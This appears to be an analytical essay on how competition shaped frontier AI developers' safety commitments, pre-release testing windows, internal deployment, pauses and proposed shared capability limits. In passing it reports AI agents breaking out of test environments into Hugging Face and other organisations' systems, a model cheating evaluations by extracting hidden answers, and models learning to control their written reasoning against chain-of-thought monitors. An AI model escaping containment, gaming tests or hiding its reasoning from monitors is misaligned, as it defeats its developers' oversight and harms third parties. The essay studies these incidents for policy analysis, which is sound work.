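| A competitor has a better safeguard | There is strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better than Anthropic's, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | It will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything |

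The promises to delay in the first two rows cover only "highly capable" models. In Anthropic's July text, a model qualifies if it could replace the company's entire research staff at no more than about five times the cost. It also qualifies if AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of automated research, compared with both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Anthropic says a steady rate of progress would not count, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI. A model could therefore be dangerous in the hands of a terrorist long before either promise applied to it.

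Even with such models, the first two scenarios leave a case uncovered. If Anthropic and two competitors all have highly capable models and one competitor is careless, Anthropic has made no promise to delay, because it isn't in the lead and its competitors don't all have strong safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the policy for this situation. The policy leaves the decision to Anthropic's judgement, although the company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

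According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's old policy started with demanding safeguards, which the company could relax if competitors did not match them. They say it now starts with less demanding safeguards and strengthens them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

### How matching rules play out

A simplified example shows why the starting point matters. Suppose three developers have equally capable models, and an outsider scores their safeguards at 80, 60 and 40 out of 100. All three then adopt the same rule.

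| | Score today | Each may fall to just above the least careful | Each must match its rivals if all of them score at least 70 | Each copies any better safeguard that costs no more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | 80 | 41 | 80 | 80 |
| Second developer | 60 | 41 | 60 | 70 |
| Third developer | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Average | 60 | 41 | 60 | 70 |

A rule that lets developers fall to just above the least careful one can bring them all down to about 40, but no lower, because the third developer has no less careful rival to cite. OpenAI's fourth condition has this effect. Anthropic's 2024 exception set no such minimum, so in principle one developer could have dropped to 35, another could have cited that and dropped to 30, and so on.

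The promise to match strong rivals changes nothing. The second developer doesn't have to improve because the third scores only 40, and the third doesn't have to improve because the second scores only 60. If the third reached 70 by itself, all of the second's rivals would be strong, and it would have to follow. A rule like this binds a developer only when it is the last one lagging behind, so it can't start a race to the top and helps only at the end of one.

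The last column assumes that each developer could cheaply copy safeguards that make up half of its gap from the leader. No developer has to wait for the least careful company, and the average rises to 70. This resembles Anthropic's third scenario, which has attracted much less attention than the loss of its pause commitment. Williams and Freund welcomed the third scenario and urged other companies to make the same commitment. But it covers only safeguards Anthropic could adopt as cheaply as its competitor did, and it doesn't require Anthropic to delay a launch.

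The real clauses are less mechanical than this example. OpenAI's clause says that the company "could" adjust, and a company may decide that a public admission would hurt it more than the safeguards do. OpenAI would also need a rival with a comparably dangerous model, and would have to decide separately for each kind of risk. Nobody can reduce a developer's safeguards to a single score. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its scenarios applies and will have to use its best judgement. The example therefore shows what the rules would permit or require in a simple world, and is not a forecast that safeguards will fall to the level of the worst developer.

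### The reasons companies gave

Sorting the main loosened promises by their stated reasons gives a rough idea of how much competition had to do with them.

| Stated reason | Changes |
|---|---|
| What rivals do or might do | Anthropic's wider exception (2024); Google DeepMind's condition (February 2025); OpenAI's clause (April 2025); the end of Anthropic's pause commitment (2026) |
| Better understanding of the risk | Anthropic no longer defines the next level's tests in advance (March 2025); Anthropic's narrower rule on insiders (May 2025); OpenAI moves persuasion out of its framework (April 2025) |
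| The old rule was impractical | Anthropic's longer testing interval (2024); OpenAI stops tracking nuclear and radiological risks as a main category (April 2025) |
| Several reasons | Anthropic turns protection against theft by states into an industry recommendation (2026): partly rivals, partly impractical |
| None | Anthropic removes nuclear and radiological weapons (2026) |

OpenAI had previously tested whether its models were dangerously persuasive, but then said that this risk didn't fit its definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It said it would handle persuasion through its usage rules and investigations. It also dropped nuclear risks, arguing that nobody can study them fully without access to classified information. Anthropic dropped nuclear risks ten months later without saying why. Williams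 and Freund guess that it no longer considered such a catastrophe likely.

Companies choose which reasons to give, so the table can't show why they actually changed their promises. Blaming rivals can be as convenient as claiming to have learned something, since "we would do this if the others did" sounds better than "we found this too expensive". Protection against state-level theft is the clearest example, because it is very hard to build and also slows research. The slowdown matters as much as it does only because other companies are racing.

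The companies attribute only a minority of the changes to rivals, but one of these was to the most important promise. So far, these changes have affected companies' promises about the future more than their current safeguards. Williams and Freund note that version 3 lowered none of Anthropic's existing protections, and OpenAI has not announced any use of its clause. This is only limited reassurance, because the promises were meant for models more dangerous than those of 2025.

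Other revisions strengthened or expanded the policies. Anthropic's 2024 version added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research. OpenAI's 2025 framework put more emphasis on the risk that a model might cause harm on its own, including while only OpenAI staff were using it. Google DeepMind's third version, in September 2025, added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses. xAI replaced its draft with a finished policy in August 2025, and Meta added loss of control to the risks its policy covers in April 2026. Legal deadlines were approaching for much of this period, so these additions are weak evidence of a race to the top, just as the "better understanding" row is weak evidence of a race to the bottom.

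### The dispute over version 3

Zvi regards version 3 as a broken promise, whatever its merits. He bases this more on what Anthropic let people believe than on the policy's exact wording, which had always allowed revisions and openly included an exception for rivals. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied them to the mast. When a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic couldn't have read it.

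People made decisions on that basis, including whether to work for Anthropic and whether to defend it. Zvi compares this with an earlier impression that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capability, which the company also did little to correct. He concludes that there are now "no commitments, only statements of intent". He also expects wider damage, because governments and other laboratories will trust any developer's promises less, and because people who never wanted to slow down can now cite Anthropic in support.

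On his reading, the new policy also goes well beyond the old exception, which applied when a rival had already crossed a dangerous line, or was about to, and Anthropic would add only a little to the risk. Under the new policy, Anthropic may cross that line first and may add a lot to the risk.

Karnofsky's defence, as Zvi reports it, is that nobody knows enough to choose binding commitments wisely years in advance, so a company that makes them will sometimes promise the wrong thing, as Anthropic already has. He was not at the company when it made the original commitments and had long described them as looser than many of his colleagues did. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, said more ruefully that the company had "misjudged what the environment would look like" and was now looking for commitments that would have more effect when governments and rivals were less cooperative than it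 had hoped.

Anthropic offers disclosure in place of the pause. In a Risk Report, the company has to explain why it believes the benefits of going ahead justify the danger, so the public could in principle learn from it that the industry's overall risk is too high. The Roadmap is meant to put pressure on Anthropic's staff by giving them public goals they would be embarrassed to miss. By April 2026 Anthropic had reported meeting two of these goals: launching a set of ambitious security research projects, and finishing an internal report on how keeping data for longer might improve its safeguards. These are real steps but fairly easy ones, since launching a project is much simpler than getting it to work.

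Williams and Freund viewed the change rather negatively at first, but more positively as they studied it. They thought Anthropic had three choices. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise but use the exception instead of pausing, which would tempt it to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer something else. They preferred the third choice, partly because they had never thought a pause likely.

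They still thought something serious had been lost, because a pause would have shown the world that Anthropic believed the danger was real, and nobody could have dismissed such a sacrifice as marketing. A report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies a release will not have the same effect. They also complained that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. It could have promised, for instance, a minimum budget for its safety goals regardless of what rivals did. And if the problem really is collective action, they argued, the company should be pushing harder for regulation.

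The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Zvi says openly abandoning a promise is better than quietly breaking it later. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable, that Anthropic was right to drop it, and that people should hold the company to account for having made it. The two sides still disagree about how likely Anthropic was to keep its promise to pause. If it would never have paused, version 3 removed only a false impression. But even a modest chance that it would have paused makes the loss large, because the promise would have mattered most in the rare case where a model was ready to sell before its safeguards were ready.

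I think the critics are right that Anthropic broke a promise, but I also find the defence's account of the alternatives convincing. The AI Safety Index's expert panel seems to have seen some value in the replacement, since Anthropic's grade for its written policy rose in the next edition. But a panel can grade only what a policy contains, and the old promise was never tested in the situation it was written for. Zvi has said he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost to itself.

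Williams and Freund also worried that companies that had modelled their policies on Anthropic's would use version 3 as an excuse to weaken their own, without disclosing more in return. Meta's revision two months later added a risk to those it covers, and in August OpenAI promised more safeguards during training, so the first signs did not suggest a general retreat. OpenAI's rewritten framework will be a harder test. The April 2025 version required the company to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and that rule, unlike the one on careless rivals, has no exception for competitors' conduct.

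## Testing time before release

A developer can cut its safety testing without changing its policy. Suppose a company plans to spend six weeks finishing a model and four weeks testing it, then hears that a rival will launch in eight weeks and moves its own launch forward to match. It can't finish the model much faster, and launching a weaker one would defeat the purpose, so the two weeks come out of testing. If training then overruns by a week, only one week of testing is left, a cut of three quarters in a schedule that was shortened by a fifth.

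Outside testers are the most exposed to shortened schedules, because they usually receive the model last. They could start earlier, but developers keep changing a model until shortly before launch. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that a version handed over 20 working days ahead may differ too much from the one customers get. Testing a later version avoids this problem but leaves little time. If the company has already announced a launch date, testers who find something serious in the last few days are asking it to cancel that date publicly.

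### Measuring the window

The testing window is the time between safety testers receiving a near-final model and the model's release. The date the testers report their results also matters, because the company needs time to act on them. All three dates are public for GPT-5. METR received a first version on 10 July 2025 and had preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI launched the model on 7 August. The window was four weeks. METR worked for about three of them, and OpenAI had six days to respond.

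Developers seldom publish detailed dates for their pre-release testing. The fullest collection is miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which supplies most of the entries below. Miclchen used an AI model to gather the dates from system cards and testers' reports, then spot-checked the results. The list includes two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

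| Model and launch | Who tested | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | OpenAI and outside experts | About six months, including safety research and changes to the model | OpenAI's statement |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Outside groups | "A number of weeks" | Google's technical report |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside experts | About ten weeks, on changing versions | Inferred from dates in the system card |
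| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI's safety team | About a week | Press reports, unnamed sources |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | METR's report |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier version | System card |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Mostly a single week | METR's report |
| o3, April 2025 | Staff and outside testers | "Days" | Press reports, unnamed sources |
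| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks | System card and METR's report |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | METR's report |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | 7 days at most | System card |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | METR's report |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | System card |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | System card |
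| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 (limited) | Outside groups, including governments | Not stated | System card |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | System card |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 (limited) | METR | Not stated | METR's report |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | AISI | "A limited amount of testing time" | System card |
| Google and xAI, 2026 releases | Outside groups | No period listed | miclchen's list, which runs to April 2026 |

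Some entries measure how long a tester had access to the model, and others how long the tester spent working. Because miclchen included only models with a published duration, companies that publish nothing can't look bad in the list. Google has a single entry, from 2024, and xAI has none.

Most of the fall in testing time came between GPT-4 and the models of 2024, but GPT-4's testing time is hard to compare with that of later models. According to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration for GPT-4, so the figure includes time for fixing problems as well as finding them. OpenAI also began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, before ChatGPT set off the AI boom, so it did much of this work when it had fewer rivals. A longer testing period is what one would expect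 under those conditions if competition shortens testing, but GPT-4 is only one model.

Testing time shows no steady decline after 2024. METR had six days with OpenAI's o1-preview, three weeks with GPT-5 and two weeks with a later, smaller update. AISI had eight days with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6, which came out about ten weeks later.

Nearly all of these periods fall short of the EU's code of practice, which has since described at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. METR received GPT-5 exactly 20 working days before launch, and no other outside tester with a stated period on a near-final model had that long. Charnock and colleagues write that with three weeks or less, testers can use existing tools and find obvious problems but usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones.

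Short testing periods can keep outside evaluators from giving a formal assessment. Apollo Research received a first version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, twelve days before launch. It concluded that the experiments it needed would take significant time to develop, and gave no formal assessment. Anthropic had acknowledged the same problem with Sonnet 4.5, describing its arrangement with outside testers as "fairly short notice" with "very rapid turnaround".

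### Evidence that rivals set the pace

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. An unnamed source later said that the company had sent out invitations to the launch party before its safety team ran the tests. "We basically failed at the process," the source said, according to Windows Central. According to the system card, outside experts tested GPT-4o from early March. Both accounts can be true if the experts had ten weeks with unfinished versions and the safety team had only a few days with the final one.

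In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days, citing eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). One current tester called the change "reckless" and said this was the time to be more cautious (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*). Sources said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI (The Decoder, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*).

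This is the most direct testimony that rivals caused a cut in testing, since it comes from people close to the work. But they are all anonymous, and METR had three weeks with o3, so "days" can't describe every tester's experience. Which tests were limited may matter more than the overall cut in time. OpenAI had promised to check whether someone could make a model more dangerous by training it further on specialised data, such as material about biology. This requires custom datasets and outside experts, and the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done it only with older, less capable models. A company in a hurry is likely to drop its slowest tests first, and these can be the most informative.

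The report also said that OpenAI had tested earlier versions of models instead of the ones it released, which a former technical employee called bad practice. OpenAI replied that the versions were nearly identical. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, partly by automating its tests.

A few days of testing may not always be enough. Windows Central reported that, according to someone familiar with GPT-4's testing, testers found dangerous capabilities only after two months. A week-long test in 2023 would have missed them, though better tools might now find the same problems sooner.

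Launch dates are weaker evidence than this testimony. With several companies releasing models every few months, some launches will fall close together by chance, and a company can pick a date to attract attention without cutting any tests. To show that a developer shortened its testing because of a rival, one would need the original schedule, which developers don't publish.

### Late and missing system cards

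Outsiders learn about testing mainly from system cards, and in 2025 three leading developers released models without one. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) found that Google had launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without its report, apparently violating promises made to the US government and at international summits. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 that April, and a spokesperson said the model wasn't a frontier model. When xAI released Grok 4 in July, it said it had evaluated the model internally but gave no details (Nolan, 2025).

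OpenAI's explanation has some merit, because a model weaker than those already on sale probably adds little danger. But the developer decides which models count as frontier models, and outsiders can't check that decision without the test results. xAI's answer is harder to defend, since Grok 4 was its most advanced model.

System cards for the main OpenAI and Anthropic releases of 2026 were mostly on time. OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on 9 July, the day of general release, and Anthropic published a card for Claude Mythos Preview even though it wasn't making the model generally available. The exception was GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released in March with a card that covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. The Pro version seems to be the same model with extra computing power to try several lines of reasoning and choose the best.

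OpenAI has treated its Pro models this way since o3-pro in 2025, reasoning that tests of the underlying model are a good guide to the Pro version too. That is usually sensible, but extra computing power can raise a model's scores, which matters if the ordinary version is just below a capability threshold. OpenAI recognised this with GPT-5 and ran separate biology tests on the Pro version. It published no such results for GPT-5.4 Pro.

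A system card published on launch day may also be unfinished. OpenAI released the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) with the model on 3 September. Six days later, when customers were already using Astra, it expanded the section on the model's behaviour, adding that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

### Automation, smaller updates and staged launches

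A shorter testing window doesn't always mean less testing. Automated tests can do in hours what once took people weeks, and OpenAI uses substantial computing power for them. One measured part of its automated search for ways past Astra's safeguards used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, or about 300 chips running day and night for four weeks. That figure excludes the computing power used by the attacking models.

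But people still have to interpret the results. METR (2026) estimated the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting those attempts as failures gave an estimate of about 11 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered neither number a robust measurement. It relied partly on other evidence, including scores that OpenAI shared, to conclude that the model wasn't far beyond other models at the time.

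METR had good access, including to the final version of the model and its unedited reasoning. It disclosed that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information, although METR didn't change any conclusions at OpenAI's request. A longer testing period wouldn't by itself have given METR that access or removed OpenAI's right to block conclusions.

Smaller updates are another good reason for shorter tests. If a company releases four modest improvements a year instead of one large one, it can test each for less time and still do as much testing overall. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes this as the purpose of OpenAI's automated checks, which more thorough reviews supplement. METR, for example, judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk, incremental improvement on GPT-5 and spent two weeks on it instead of three.

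Astra does not fit this pattern. In tests by the security company Irregular, it solved 86 of 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI still couldn't complete its tests of whether people could monitor Astra during long tasks, and limited time reduced the depth of its analysis. These tests mattered because AISI had found that Astra was much better than its predecessor at controlling what its written reasoning revealed.

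Staged access makes the release date less clear. A developer can give the model to a few vetted customers, keep testing, and open it to everyone later. GPT-5.6 Sol went to selected partners on 26 June 2026 and to the public 13 days later. Before the first stage, OpenAI had spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses in its safeguards. Staging protects against misuse by the public, provided the company would still postpone the second stage if it found a problem. It offers less protection against a model that might act harmfully on its own, because the model could do so while only the first customers have access.

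### Models held back

Competition does not always push developers to release models sooner. In April 2026, Anthropic chose on its own to keep its best model, the finished Claude Mythos Preview, off the general market. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help, so Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners for defensive security work. Anthropic noted in the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction. Six weeks earlier, the company had dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

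Anthropic gave up general sales of Mythos Preview while rivals kept selling their models, which is hard to reconcile with the prediction that no developer will hold back a model unless its rivals do too. The sacrifice was limited, though. Anthropic could still use the model itself, and a company that says its model is too powerful to sell gets a good deal of publicity. By late June, Anthropic had also released two successors, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

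OpenAI's handling of Astra is the other main example. On 6 August 2026, its staff concluded that they could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber capabilities. The next day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it was pausing any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, it wrote in "Path to Astra" that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release over "the past several weeks" while it strengthened and tested its protections. It launched Astra on 3 September, four weeks after the staff reached their conclusion. OpenAI has not published the original launch date, so outsiders cannot tell how long the delay was.

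Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes the delay as possibly the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get past a model's training, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

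OpenAI restricted access to Astra's most dangerous skills for longer than it restricted access to the model itself. Most paying customers were due to receive Astra within days of the first organisations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). But in OpenAI's tests, the standard version completed 2.4% of requests to write code demonstrating that a flaw could be exploited, while the version for vetted security workers completed 92%. OpenAI accepted that the restrictions would sometimes block legitimate work, so the restrictions had a commercial cost.

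OpenAI waited despite strong competitive pressure. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) portrays the company as trying to regain the initiative and reports its claim that Astra surpassed Anthropic's best models. Semafor also notes that the phased launch resembled Anthropic's handling of Mythos. OpenAI may have been copying a rival, which would be a race to the top in the area of safety practice where it is most expensive. But OpenAI also had its own reasons to wait, since its policy required stronger safeguards at the Critical level and its agents had recently broken into Hugging Face.

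Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April, but OpenAI still released GPT-5.5 later that month, after SecureBio had spent eight days testing the model's knowledge of biology. The release was reasonable if GPT-5.5 was less dangerous than Mythos Preview. Each company seems to have held back its own models when it judged them dangerous, regardless of what the other was doing.

Two other restrictions in 2026 came from the US government. It limited access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after Anthropic had released them, and Anthropic trained a new filter against a reported way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards before bringing that model back. The decision also put pressure on OpenAI, which at the administration's request first released GPT-5.6 only to approved partners (Fortune, 2026). The Next Web (2026) called this the first time an American company had launched a frontier model under a government-managed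 access list. OpenAI said that such a process should not become the long-term default. It released the model generally after the administration approved it, according to Quartz (2026).

In an earlier voluntary case, in July 2025, OpenAI postponed a model whose weights it planned to publish, a week before the intended launch. Sam Altman said the company needed time for more safety tests and didn't know how long they would take, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025). The delay came three months after the Financial Times story, so the same company could rush one launch and delay another. A developer has more reason to delay a model like this because it can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

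### Use inside the company

All of these dates measure how long the public waits for a model, but a developer's own staff get it sooner. Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview widely available inside the company on 24 February 2026, after spending 24 hours checking whether the model might damage its internal systems. It published the system card six weeks later, on 7 April, according to *Overview*, hugobowne's guide to the document. If the testing window ended at first widespread use instead of public release, it would have been one day long.

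Even that was an improvement, because Anthropic had never arranged such a review before. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes the review as an important detail that others had overlooked. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI likewise introduced tests that a model like Astra must pass before staff can use it, followed by a period of restricted use. It also began monitoring all work in which the model uses tools.

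The break-in is the clearest evidence that a model can do harm before its release. OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off during the test in which its agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's models hacked three companies during tests that lacked the monitoring it uses on public versions. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, telling reporters that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". Developers have a legitimate reason to switch safeguards off in some tests, but they then have to rely on containing the model, which failed in these cases.

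Internal use also makes it easier for a developer to delay a launch and test for longer. The developer still loses sales, but its research doesn't slow down if staff are already using the model to write code and run experiments. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, a 2026 paper, describes internal use as "upstream" of public release because it affects which systems exist later and how soon. A company could therefore hold a model back from customers for months while using it to pull further ahead, which makes a delayed launch much weaker evidence that a developer has slowed down.

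The pressure to hurry then shifts to the earlier date when staff first get the model. A rival whose researchers start using a strong model a month sooner gains a month of faster research, regardless of who launches first. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) suggested that companies might run internal systems with fewer safety constraints than public ones and discover problems only after something had gone wrong. It called this speculative, but the incidents of 2026 confirmed it.

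Some developers may eventually not release their strongest research models. In *AI Researchers' Views*, half of the 20 participants who clearly answered the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected a public release. A model that is never released has no pre-release testing period and may have no system card.

The law covers only part of this gap. California requires developers to send regulators quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), the law doesn't specify what information about that use developers should disclose. The paper proposes that they report what their internal models can do, how staff use them, which safeguards apply and who oversees them. It would also be useful for developers to report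 when internal use began. Outsiders know about the six weeks with Mythos Preview only because Anthropic chose to publish that information.

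## Pauses, shared limits and legal minimums

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI stopped parts of its own work at least three times, although no rival had promised to do the same. Developers often argue that holding back alone would put them at too great a disadvantage, and these pauses are the closest thing so far to a test of this.

### OpenAI's pauses

The July pause was the smallest. OpenAI had let some staff use an unreleased model built for long tasks, and the model failed in ways that the company's tests had missed. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI said it had paused access and used the failures to design new tests.

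After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI halted research jobs in which its frontier models could run code or use tools to reach the internet, then decided job by job which could restart. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards its better attempts. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it announced the pause on 18 August.

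The autumn pause went further. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

Concern inside OpenAI had become public by then. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) linked the company's more cautious tone to resignations, warnings from former researchers and disclosures about AI agents breaking out of test environments. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Altman had also told a newsletter writer that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Misalignment means that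 a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Employees are often the only people who can object to an unreleased model, because customers and raters have never seen it.

OpenAI has said that the pauses set it back but has not quantified the setback. In August it wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". In November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The two training pauses together lasted less than four weeks. OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the pauses did not drop it from the leading group.

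The monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August may slow its work more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use. With a fixed supply of chips, a company would get about 17% less work done, equivalent to losing two months every year. That is an upper limit, since OpenAI does not monitor all its work this way, but unlike a pause, the slowdown is ongoing.

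The September pause may also have come at a convenient time. Siddiqui reported that OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. If the company could switch idle training chips to serving customers, it gave up less by pausing then than it would have when demand was lower.

No rival publicly joined either training pause. In August, Axios reported Anthropic's position that its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. That position is hard to reconcile with the four cases Anthropic had reported by September, in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from a test (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

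On 30 November, nine months after Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause alone, Amodei announced that the company was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Amodei said the main purpose was to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, and that no specific incident had prompted the delay.

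Each company has now slowed its training, as well as its launches, without a matching promise from the other. But the pauses lasted only weeks, and each company was close enough to the lead to expect to make up the lost time. Neither has shown that it would keep waiting while a rival pulled clearly ahead.

### Which practices spread

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also changed how they train and check their models. Only some of the new practices spread from one company to the other.

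| Practice | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Written safety argument | Wants one before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues | Already published Risk Reports every three to six months, covering its riskiest internal models |
| Outside assessors working inside the company | Pledged in September, pilot in November | Pledged before OpenAI |
| Rule for unresolved alerts | Staff should pause a job if they can't dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes | No matching rule announced |
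| Wait before a new model helps to build the next one | Tests, then a period of restricted use for models like Astra | A 24-hour review for Mythos Preview, and a 14-day wait announced in November |
| Publishing pretraining scores | 22 November | 4 December |

The written argument in the first row would ideally be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that nobody can yet make an equally rigorous argument for AI, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. Anthropic's Risk Reports have a similar purpose, but the company produces them on a calendar schedule. Safety staff have more power when the company must finish the document before training continues, provided that someone is willing to stop the run if the argument is weak.

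Access for outside assessors is the best example of one company matching another's promise and then delivering less. Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same pledge on 12 September. On 16 November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced a pilot with four organisations.

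Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models try to undermine their own controls (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). METR is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks on site to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). The interpretability company Goodfire is studying the models' internals, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

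The assessors have less freedom than employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to staff, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

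Apollo did win some useful protections. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and Apollo can say publicly if OpenAI refuses to confirm an employee's statement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the voluntary pilot but concluded that it did not meet Altman's pledge. That seems right. A rival's example led OpenAI to make the pledge quickly and to give outside evaluators partial access.

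### A limit for everyone

Altman raised the possibility of a voluntary pause with rival developers at an OpenAI staff meeting in September. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), published on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on a level of capability that none of them would exceed until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. They would then agree on the next level and milestone.

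Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Those monitors become less effective as models learn to recognise tests and control what they write. According to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026), he expects AI to help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, which could speed up progress on capability more than on safety.

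On 30 November, Altman and Brockman then called for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers could raise the limits over time, but before each increase they would have to show that their safeguards were adequate (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

A common limit would reduce the penalty for caution because a company that stopped at it would know that its rivals had to stop there too. The Seoul commitments and Appendix A of Anthropic's policy leave each company to make its own judgements, but Pachocki wants one threshold and one test for passing it. He hasn't proposed a figure for the first limit, and Altman and Brockman also left the exact threshold open.

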